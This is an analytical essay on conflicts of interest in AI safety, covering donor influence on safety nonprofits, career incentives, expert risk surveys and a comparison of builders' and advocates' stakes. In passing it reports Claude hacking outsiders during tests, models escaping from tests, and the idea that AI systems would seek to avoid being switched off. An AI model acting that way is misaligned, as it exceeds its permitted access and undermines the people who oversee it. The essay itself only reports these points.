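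Much of the new criticism was about Anthropic's recent actions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine that the safety advocate Nathan Calvin made in October. They include the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy and $500 billion in deals for computing power. Calvin also objected to a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws, and to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained why Claude had hacked outsiders during tests. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

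In a long reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, treated four as ordinary business, and defended the two changes to its safety policies, saying the company needed flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as its support for SB 53 and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. The criticism seems to respond to Anthropic's conduct, but we can't tell from a list about one company whether its author would be equally hard on the others.

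SaferAI rates twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its main funder, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round, and an Anthropic researcher on SaferAI's advisory board advises on the rating method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has nevertheless downgraded Anthropic three times, although the scores it quotes (2.2, then 1.9, then the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two reductions. Anthropic still consistently ranks first.

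The lower scores are evidence that SaferAI doesn't defer completely to Tallinn's investment. They are weaker evidence about whether it favours Anthropic over its rivals, because a stricter method could have lowered everyone's score. The phrase "the equivalent of" suggests that the scale changed at some point. Anthropic's first place doesn't prove favouritism, since Anthropic may deserve it. There would be real grounds for suspicion if Anthropic's lead shrank when raters with no connection to Anthropic or Tallinn applied the same 65 criteria to the same documents.

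Muehlhauser offered broader evidence after people doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticised AI companies. He posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected, and called it a convenience sample, meaning that the colleague took whatever was easy to find. Readers soon spotted a mistake, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, the journalism project that two of the listed writers worked for. A list like this can show that grantees do criticise the companies, but not how often they hold back or whether they hold back more over Anthropic than over OpenAI.

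### What does Moskovitz want?

Moskovitz doesn't seem to fit the usual assumption behind the theory that money buys silence, which is that donors want to hear good things about companies they have invested in. According to the *New York Times* article that Jacobine excerpts, he gave money to OpenAI early on and fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial. He has since said repeatedly on social media that Anthropic, too, may be moving faster than society can control.

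He could be more protective of Anthropic in private, and his call for all the leading companies to slow down is easier on Anthropic than a call aimed at it alone would be. Still, it would be a strange call to make if he wanted to raise Anthropic's share price.

His position also weakens some of the evidence on the other side. A group with Coefficient money that attacks Anthropic for racing goes against the financial interest of a nonprofit that Moskovitz chose, but it agrees with Moskovitz. The attack shows that the group isn't protecting the shares, but not that it is willing to annoy its donor. Attacking something he believes in, or Coefficient itself, would be a harder test. *Transformer*, which depends mainly on Coefficient, passed a mild version of this test in March when it reported an accusation that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

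### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

The accusation came from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she calls Anthropic perhaps the most insidious of the AI companies, because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence will be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. The title adapts a Roman senator's call to destroy Carthage. If donors with a stake in Anthropic wanted to withhold money from one of its critics, PauseAI US would be an obvious candidate.

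Elmore, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, says that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy. She says she now knows it declined "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She doesn't repeat the reasons it gave, and she cites no document or witness to support her claim about its motive.

Muehlhauser has said that Open Philanthropy turns down most of the opportunities it considers, for many different reasons, so people can't infer the reason from a refusal alone. He thinks that people who expect a catastrophe should say so loudly and often, but in his view most concrete progress on the worst risks has come from people working for years behind the scenes, "not from splashy public communications". He was not discussing PauseAI US, but his view suggests a reason, unrelated to anyone's shares, why a funder might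 pass over a protest group. A funder with friends at Anthropic can hold that view sincerely and also find it convenient.

Elmore's conduct is another possible explanation. PauseAI, a separate international organisation, has cut ties with the leadership of PauseAI US over attacks on people's character. In the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, some readers call Elmore's attacks cruel, and others defend her as one of the few people willing to say that working for an AI company is wrong. She has called for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees. These quarrels may well put funders off now, but they can't explain a decision made in 2023 unless Open Philanthropy expected them.

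Other donors have supported her. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, about 45% of the $440,000 annual budget Elmore had projected. She also names Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's funders. So a group that campaigns to end Anthropic's main business has received money from a fund backed by an Anthropic investor.

That source may since have closed. A commenter on the disendorsement says the fund has blocked all grants for advocacy, including any to PauseAI. If so, the rule would also exclude a group that lobbied for laws Anthropic liked, so it is poor evidence that Tallinn is protecting his shares. But campaigners are more likely than researchers to demand a halt, so a ban on advocacy, whatever its purpose, takes more money from people who want one.

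### How donors can shape a field without instructing anyone

In March 2026 a member of an online forum for effective altruists published an essay about how this might happen across the whole field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises the cycle it describes. Effective altruism encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some of them joined AI companies. Those companies became enormously valuable, which made their staff rich. The staff now give to nonprofits that share their outlook, including some that evaluate their employers. Nobody designed the cycle, and everyone in it may be sincere.

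Two hypothetical safety groups each have a budget of $1 million. One develops tests that companies can use, and the other argues that companies should stop. Donors who work at Anthropic find the tests more useful, so the first group's budget grows by 40% a year and the second's by 10%. After five years, the first has $5.4 million and the second $1.6 million. The first employs more people, trains more newcomers and answers more calls from journalists. Someone who surveyed the field would conclude that most experts favour working with the companies, although neither group had changed its position or received any instructions.

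*Transformer* thinks organisations such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic shares, but that groups whose evaluations feed into Anthropic's safety policy could do very well. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Donors who agree with him will look for groups that propose such measures. They are also unlikely to support organisations that want AI to develop without restraint, so their funding would favour a middle position, not simply the most flattering one.

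A funder can also decide which groups exist. Coefficient's AI safety team has advertised for staff to identify gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient directs 30 to 40% of tracked AI safety funding. It quotes the founder of a small research organisation who failed to win a $1 million grant and concluded that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

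The best-documented case of a donor's preferences limiting this funding involves Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, rather than Anthropic. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that other donors paid for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that the restriction discourages people from making proposals. The critic also guessed that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz. Even if that guess is wrong, a group's leaders might share it and avoid criticising him.

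The forum essay argues that depending on a donor becomes a problem when it weakens a group's ability to publish findings that would hurt the donor, even if no such findings have yet come up. This is its reply to the obvious objection that every movement funds what it believes in. The essay's account of the danger seems right, but it is difficult to check what a group could do under pressure until the pressure arrives.

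The essay therefore makes some predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will become the dominant source of funding for AI safety nonprofits, at more than about 40% of the total.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or from outside the industry.

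The essay would count itself wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

These predictions are more useful than most of the accusations in this dispute, but they would not settle it. Funding could reach the 40% simply because Anthropic's staff kept their promises, whatever effect the money had. The essay could also be right about the 40% and still fail its own test on funding, since a field could get 45% of its money from Anthropic shares and 55% from outside the industry. METR might grow more slowly because of its own rules on donations, even if no donor held its findings against it. The prediction about binding limits is the most informative, although a group can also fall behind because it is badly run or its ideas are unpopular.

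Several things could weaken the cycle. Governments now pay for some AI safety work, as do foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur. But the US National Science Foundation runs its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, one of the older sources of money. Anthropic's staff also disagree with one another, and some may choose to fund its critics. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers its staff, many of whom have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. A policy on personal gain is worth having, but it doesn't address a grantmaker's sincere preference for evaluators over protesters.

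### What would settle the question?

The evidence lacks a systematic comparison of what groups say with who pays them. Researchers would need a dated record of grants, including the original source of the money, and a collection of the groups' public statements. They would also need a list of similar incidents at different companies, such as models escaping from tests or companies weakening their safety policies. Whoever classifies the statements should not know who funds each group.

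Suppose the researchers found 50 pairs of comparable incidents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI in each pair. Groups whose donors hold Anthropic shares criticise OpenAI for 30 of its incidents and Anthropic for 15. Groups without such donors criticise OpenAI for 30 and Anthropic for 25. Both sets of groups criticise Anthropic less, perhaps because it responds better when things go wrong. But the gap is 15 incidents among the groups with Anthropic-linked donors and only five among the others. Anthropic's conduct can't easily explain the extra ten, because both sets were reacting to the same events.

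Grants from the OpenAI Foundation offer a way to check the result. If funding makes groups more lenient toward their donors, those that depend on the foundation should be unusually lenient toward OpenAI. If they too are most lenient toward Anthropic, friendship or a shared outlook is a more likely cause than anyone's shares.

Even if there were a clear gap, we wouldn't know whether the money changed the groups or the donors picked groups that were already less critical. Researchers could test this by following the same groups before and after their first large grant. The lockup delays most gifts from Anthropic's staff until spring 2027, so researchers could record now what each group says about Anthropic and publish their predictions before the money arrives. Coefficient could help by letting researchers compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. That comparison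 would also test Elmore's accusation more fairly than weighing her word against the funder's.

Judging a safety group's funding takes several years of budget data. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while the group kept spending from its reserves. Coefficient still funds Redwood, though someone who compared only those two years might think its donors had abandoned it.

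Public statements also can't show what a group decided not to publish. Researchers would have to ask, as they did in the 2002 survey of American scientists. In an anonymous survey, they could ask staff at safety groups whether they had ever softened or dropped a criticism of an AI company, which company it was, and whether they had been worried about a donor, a friend or their access to the company's models.

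## Do careers and fundraising in AI safety reward a belief in high risk?

Most people who work in AI safety would need a new career if they stopped believing that AI was dangerous. This gives them a reason to keep believing it, but for those with technical skills the reason isn't mainly money, because the companies they warn about pay much better. Reputation and friendship probably matter more. In surveys, safety researchers are far more worried than other AI experts, but the results don't show whether this is because of their jobs, because they know more about the risks, or because worried people chose the field.

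### What an advocate would lose

People often make this charge in reply to the same charge against AI builders. In 2025 several researchers left the nonprofit Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. People argued online about whether the founders' financial stake explained their relaxed view of AI risk, and one critic replied that the same reasoning applies to safety advocates. By the critic's figures, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pays its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000. The critic argued that if they announced that the risk of extinction was tiny, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. The critic thought they would also struggle to find other work, whereas Mechanize's founders could easily move into safety research. Someone else answered that Yudkowsky and Soares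 could probably do theoretical work on other dangers from AI, which governments and companies also want to prevent.

The same reasoning applies to less famous people. Donors fund safety groups because they think the danger is serious, and their grants pay for jobs. Those jobs bring speaking invitations, calls from journalists and the respect of colleagues who share the concern. A researcher who decides the danger is small loses a claim to all of this, and will most disappoint the people best able to help them find another job.

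People can feel this pressure before their income depends on AI safety. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a first-person account by someone who liked effective altruism but found its concern with AI weird. After reading two books on the subject and taking a course, the writer noticed they were "afraid of coming to the conclusion that AI risk would not matter", and so avoided reaching any conclusion.

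Safety researchers may feel more pressure than academics to believe that the risk is high, partly because their salaries are less secure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) built their own intellectual world outside the universities. A person in that world may have found their funder, employer and friends all through the belief that AI is dangerous.

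Over most of the range of opinion, though, the incentive is weak. A researcher who once put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and now puts it at 10% still has good reason to do the work, and donors still have good reason to pay for it. Only an estimate close to zero threatens the job. Very high estimates can also be awkward, because many safety researchers study and train AI models for a living and enjoy it, and they would have to stop if they concluded that all such work was too dangerous. So a career in technical safety research mostly rewards the belief that the danger is serious but manageable, rather than the highest estimates of risk.

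### Pay at nonprofits and AI companies

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough pay figures of $1 million a year for most researchers at frontier companies and more than $30 million for the stars. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

If the critic's figures for MIRI are right, Soares earns less than a quarter of what an ordinary researcher at a frontier company earns, and Yudkowsky earns about 60% of that amount. They lead one of the best-known groups in the field, so most safety staff presumably earn less than they do. A researcher who takes $235,000 at a nonprofit instead of $1 million at OpenAI gives up more than $3.8 million over five years, so money alone would not explain that choice.

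But that comparison only applies to people the companies would hire as researchers. A campaigner or policy analyst usually can't get $1 million a year from OpenAI, and a safety group may pay them as well as any other employer would. Epoch AI puts a postdoctoral researcher's pay at around $50,000, so a young academic who couldn't get a company job might well earn more by moving into AI safety.

The companies also hire many people who think AI is dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a senior researcher's estimate, made just after Jacob Coxon resigned. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately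 pacing AI development. The signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

A worried engineer can therefore earn a company salary and stay worried. Some safety programmes make the move into a company easier. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a poll of people at a February 2026 meeting, quotes a respondent who thinks that most of the field's fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". But the engineer can't easily campaign for the company to shut down while earning that salary. Money therefore gives technical people a reason to avoid concluding that the companies should stop, but little reason to believe or doubt that AI is dangerous.

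### How estimates differ between groups

The usual benchmark for AI researchers' views is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, and the average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

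*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before it began, using nearly the same question. The average answer was 50.5%, and the median was between 40% and 60%. The paper suggests that the gap between the two surveys is partly because the audience chose to come, although the wording of the question differed slightly and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between them. Attending the event was not a job, so the gap shows how much selection might affect estimates even without career incentives.

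The February 2026 poll covered 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's small meeting for leaders in the field. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. The write-up warns that respondents had probably already decided that these risks deserved attention. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their beliefs and then given them memos by prominent insiders to read. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards particular views but doubted that the memos had changed many answers.

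*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared views on AI risk across professions. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff. The groups were closer on whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77% agreed that they should, and even industry staff averaged 3.71.

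The figures for safety researchers are weak evidence by themselves. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, with which Field was also affiliated. There were probably only seven of them, because all nine of their average scores fit a group of that size (1.57, for example, is 11 divided by 7). The difference from the other groups is large enough to believe, but another seven researchers could easily have produced different averages.

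*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with a much bigger sample and a different main result. In mid-2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part. About 7.6% started the survey, and 4,260 gave usable answers. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Another 4% mentioned keeping AI under human control. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

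O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3% to challenge AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". But it doesn't contradict the 5% from AI Impacts, because respondents picked their main worry for the first figure and estimated a probability for the second. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

The people who run these surveys have interests of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts is an organisation with a focus on existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey dwelt on "baseless speculation about human extinction". Researchers who found the questions silly may also have given up partway, leaving the more anxious ones.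 AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that so few people dropped out that the median would still be 5% even if all of them had been the least concerned. This is a good reply about people who started the survey, but it doesn't cover those who ignored the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey has the same problem and a lower response rate, and their paper makes clear which risks they would like policymakers to discuss.

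Two studies by forecasters compare people in the field with people outside it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 AI specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a larger panel that includes computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy specialists. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progressed slowly.

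| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same, no date | 40–60% |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
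| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | Concerned specialists, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mixed panel of experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

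Two panels of "experts" can differ almost as much as the two camps do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. For each of 18 kinds, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10%. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more such catastrophes would be at least 85%. They surely overlap, so the implied figure is lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, by contrast, put the chance of an AI-driven event that killed just 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2031 at no more than 25%.

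### Is it knowledge, selection or the job?

Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better, which assumes that people worry more once they understand the ideas.

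That may be right, but Field's data would not distinguish the effect of learning from self-selection or incentives. One engineer might read about instrumental convergence, become alarmed and take a safety job. Another might already be alarmed, and read about it and apply for that reason. A third might take a safety job because it is near home, learn the vocabulary at work and gradually come to agree with colleagues. All three would appear in the data as worried safety researchers who know the term. Sceptics can also reverse the argument. Field's safety researchers were slightly less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts, so perhaps they worry because they know less about how the technology works.

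In the adversarial collaboration, specialists and sceptical superforecasters worked together to find the questions that divided them, and neither side moved much towards the other. This is some evidence against the idea that the specialists were more worried simply because they knew more. If that were the reason, the sceptics should have become more worried as they learned what they had missed. Careers in AI safety can't explain why the superforecasters kept their views, either. But the organisers had recruited people who disagreed strongly, so some stubbornness was likely from the start.

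The 2026 panel's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that careers inflate risk estimates. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters have no particular career stake in AI risk, yet they were the most pessimistic. However, this event is much less extreme than extinction, which is the main subject of the dispute.

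Worry has also spread among people with little to gain from AI safety grants. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Security and Technology reports that a "sizable minority" of those it surveyed feared that AI would escape human control. Security professionals have their own reasons to take threats seriously, but these don't depend on AI safety's donors.

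When someone entered the field is probably better evidence of whether incentives shaped their views than their current risk estimate is. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people were concerned about superintelligent AI while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. They had published a short version of their poll of experts in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Someone who worked on AI risk then was hardly doing it for money or prestige, and more likely chose the field because they were already worried. That defence is weaker for someone who joins in 2026, when politicians ask safety groups for advice and Anthropic's staff are about to give away billions.

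Fellowships could help separate these explanations by recording applicants' estimates of the risk before selecting fellows, and later comparing the fellows' estimates with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Researchers could make a similar comparison for Coefficient's grants. If the work had changed the fellows' minds, we still wouldn't know whether it had taught them something or made disagreement uncomfortable.

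### Does alarm bring in money?

Alarming claims attract an audience. One post in Coxon's resignation thread had 24.1 million views two days later, when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. *The psychology of AI doom*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls fearmongering an easy way to get attention. It adds that fear lets companies and politicians pose as saviours, and that new rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply. It accuses a prominent backer of SB 1047, a proposed Californian safety law, of having a conflict of interest through such a business.

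It is less clear that an audience brings in donations. Most of the field's money has come from a few large funders, so groups have usually had to persuade a grantmaker, and frightening the public may not help with that. PauseAI US is among the most alarmed groups, yet its projected annual budget was about 1% of one Coefficient grant to Redwood Research, which does technical work and keeps a lower profile. People at the February summit broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than funding, which also suggests that few of its leaders felt they had to scare donors to survive. This could change as more groups compete for the new money from Anthropic's staff or appeal to the public for small donations.

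In the best-known public appeal from a safety group, the Center for AI Safety asked people to sign a statement. Published in May 2023, it read that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so a reader who accepted the 5% median from AI researchers could sign it without exaggerating.

Claims with a date or a probability are easier to get wrong. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, assuming rapid progress. "Could" is compatible with 1%, but many readers will take it to mean a much higher chance, and a charity that used such a sentence to raise money would go well beyond what most experts think. An appeal saying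 that AI will probably wipe out humanity would also overstate the view of the typical safety leader, whose estimate was 25% even with permanent disempowerment included. That appeal would still be honest if it came from a group whose own researchers believed it.

A fundraiser can also exaggerate using only true statements. A fundraiser citing the AI Impacts survey could write that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of disaster, that researchers on average see a chance of about one in six, or that roughly 40% of them see a chance above one in ten, a figure Field cites. A charity that always chose the most frightening of these would show something like the white hat bias that Cope and Allison described in obesity research.

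Confidence helps people sell books, get media appearances and gain political influence at least as much as alarm does. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", and a book arguing that there was perhaps a 5% chance of this would have been harder to sell. Andreessen, who is optimistic about AI, also chose a confident title for his essay, "Why AI Will Save the World".

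### People who changed their minds

Safety advocates often say they would love to be wrong, and there is little reason to doubt them, since the catastrophe they fear would kill them and their families too. But someone can sincerely hope that AI is safe and still dread finding out that they have wasted ten years on the problem. People who did change their minds provide better evidence than these statements do.

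*My AI vibes are shifting* lowers its author's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%. One reader replied that the reasons listed didn't seem to justify such a large change, and asked to hear more. That is a mild penalty for lowering the estimate, though 1% is still high enough to justify working on the problem.

*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* was written by someone who had thought AI safety would be a good career for them and then decided otherwise. It argues that people overestimate unlikely risks partly because very small probabilities look absurd when written out, and suggests that the chance of safety work being effective might be less than 1 in 10^50. That number seems hard to justify, but the writer evidently wasn't afraid of offending the field. However, they had only planned to work in it, so they didn't give up a salary by changing their mind.

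The writer daveshap says in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* that they joined the AI safety movement a couple of years before ChatGPT and started a YouTube channel because of it. They now argue that there is very little evidence that AI will probably kill everyone. They still publish on AI, so changing sides did not end their career as a commentator, and there is an audience for scepticism as well.

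Some people left AI safety work for reasons other than losing their belief in the risk. *Why I am no longer thinking about/working on AI safety* (Koch, 2024) begins with a philosophical argument about suffering and what an ideal future would be. *Changing the world for the worse* is by someone who quit a job in effective altruism in November 2022, the month that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the movement, collapsed. They were burned out and disillusioned, and felt vaguely guilty for years about no longer working on the world's biggest problems. The guilt eased after a friend suggested that someone who took AI risk seriously should perhaps stop working on AI altogether.

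People move the other way too. On the day Coxon resigned, Borretti (2026) explained in *The Education of a Doomer* how they had gone from generally excited about AI to extremely concerned.

These cases show that people can leave, but hardly any of them had much to lose. A stronger test would be the head of a safety nonprofit announcing that the risk was negligible and that donors should spend their money elsewhere. Such announcements are rare. This may be because incentives discourage them, or because the people who run these groups have good reasons for their views. Doubters may also leave before they reach the top. Most of them probably don't write about it, so published accounts will undercount them.

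Mechanize's founders come closest to meeting that test, since they left a respected research nonprofit to build the kind of technology that safety advocates fear. They may have lost some friends by doing so, but they also gained shares in a start-up. Their defenders say the founders formed their views on AI safety before starting the company. Safety advocates give the same defence when asked about their salaries.

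## Are the two conflicts of interest equal?

The two conflicts are not equal, though neither shows who is right about the danger of AI. Which is worse depends on what someone wants to know. Builders usually have far more money at stake, and they alone decide whether to release a model. But many safety advocates would need a new job if they stopped believing that AI is dangerous.

### Six points of comparison

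The table describes typical cases. Plenty of people on both sides don't fit it.

| | Builders | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake relative to other means | Often most of what an employee owns; billions for founders | Usually a salary, which may be the person's only income |
| Which way it pushes | Towards continuing to build and release models | Towards seeing the danger as serious but manageable; lab-linked funding adds a reason to spare the donors' companies |
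| Does it depend on a belief about risk? | No, as long as the work continues | Yes, though only an estimate near zero threatens the job |
| Alternatives | Many, but leaving early can mean losing shares | Good for technical researchers, poorer for campaigners and leaders |
| Power over AI development | Direct | Indirect, through laws, elections, grants and publicity |
| How soon an error would show | Within weeks for some releases; perhaps decades for long-range predictions | Within a few years for some policies; perhaps never for undated warnings |

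Even a short career at an AI company can leave someone with a large stake. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued and can't sell. Founders own far more, but a bigger holding doesn't necessarily put more pressure on its owner. An Anthropic founder who lost 99% of a $20 billion stake would still have $200 million. An employee counting on shares to buy a house, or an advocate with no income except a salary, might feel a much smaller loss more.

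Builders can get rich from AI without thinking it is safe. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the leader of its alignment science team, Evan Hubinger, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. An employee with that opinion keeps any shares they own, and loses money only if the opinion persuades customers, investors or governments to hold back. An advocate's job, by contrast, depends on believing that the danger is real.

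The two sides differ most in their power over the technology. Builders train the models, choose most of the tests and decide what to release. One engineer in a company of thousands has little say in this, but employees can have influence as a group. OpenAI's staff made its president retreat in an internal dispute. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using the company's Slack messages.

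Advocates can't release or stop a model themselves, so they have to persuade people who can. Lately they have done rather well at this in politics. By October, Hashim and Irwin judged that safety PACs had become a major funding force, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the quarter. Gage counts 11 midterm candidates targeted by the safety groups' populist allies. All of them lost, though some may well have lost anyway. Donors have influence too. The political theorist Rob Reich, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, describes large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". Evaluators would gain some direct power if the law required companies to let them work inside, an outcome Foundation for Freedom Online fears.

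Both sides can be wrong about the distant future for a long time without finding out. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London parish records to calculate that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo his calculation, but nobody can do that for an estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, whether it is 80% or zero.

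### Two researchers who change their minds

A hypothetical researcher at an AI company earns $300,000 a year in cash and has $10 million in unvested shares, which the researcher will receive in equal parts over the next four years only by staying at the company. Another researcher earns $200,000 a year at a safety nonprofit and has a standing offer of $1 million a year from an AI company.

The company researcher now thinks the work is safe enough to continue. If they decided it was too dangerous, resigned, and took a nonprofit job at $200,000 a year, they would earn $800,000 over four years instead of $11.2 million, or 93% less. They might also lose friends at work, and they would have to accept that they had spent years on something harmful.

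The nonprofit researcher now thinks the danger is severe. If they conclude that it is small and accept the offer, they will earn $4 million over four years instead of $800,000, a gain of $3.2 million. They will lose the respect of colleagues, a reputation built on warnings, and the feeling that their work mattered.

So both have a financial reason to prefer the conclusion that suits the company. The nonprofit researcher already turns down $800,000 a year, and evidently values something else more than the extra pay. That could be a well-founded conviction or the good opinion of friends, a non-financial interest that could bias them just as a salary could.

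The result depends heavily on the standing offer. A policy analyst at the same nonprofit might have no such offer and might earn only $120,000 elsewhere. Changing their mind and leaving would cost them $320,000 over four years, or 40% of their pay. The company researcher would lose more than 30 times as much, but the analyst might well find the change harder, because they would be living on $120,000 a year and the researcher on $200,000.

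It also matters whether the shares have vested. If the company researcher had already sold $10 million in vested shares, moving to the nonprofit would cost only $400,000 in salary over four years, plus any new shares the company would have offered.

Either researcher could change their mind and avoid these losses by telling nobody. The company researcher could wait for the shares to vest, and the nonprofit researcher could keep drawing a salary. Most people would be uncomfortable hiding their views this way, which gives both researchers a reason not to examine the question too closely.

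Coxon's case resembles the company researcher's. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have begun to vest after six. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. A general slowdown in AI would probably hurt those shares, while a scandal confined to Anthropic might help them.

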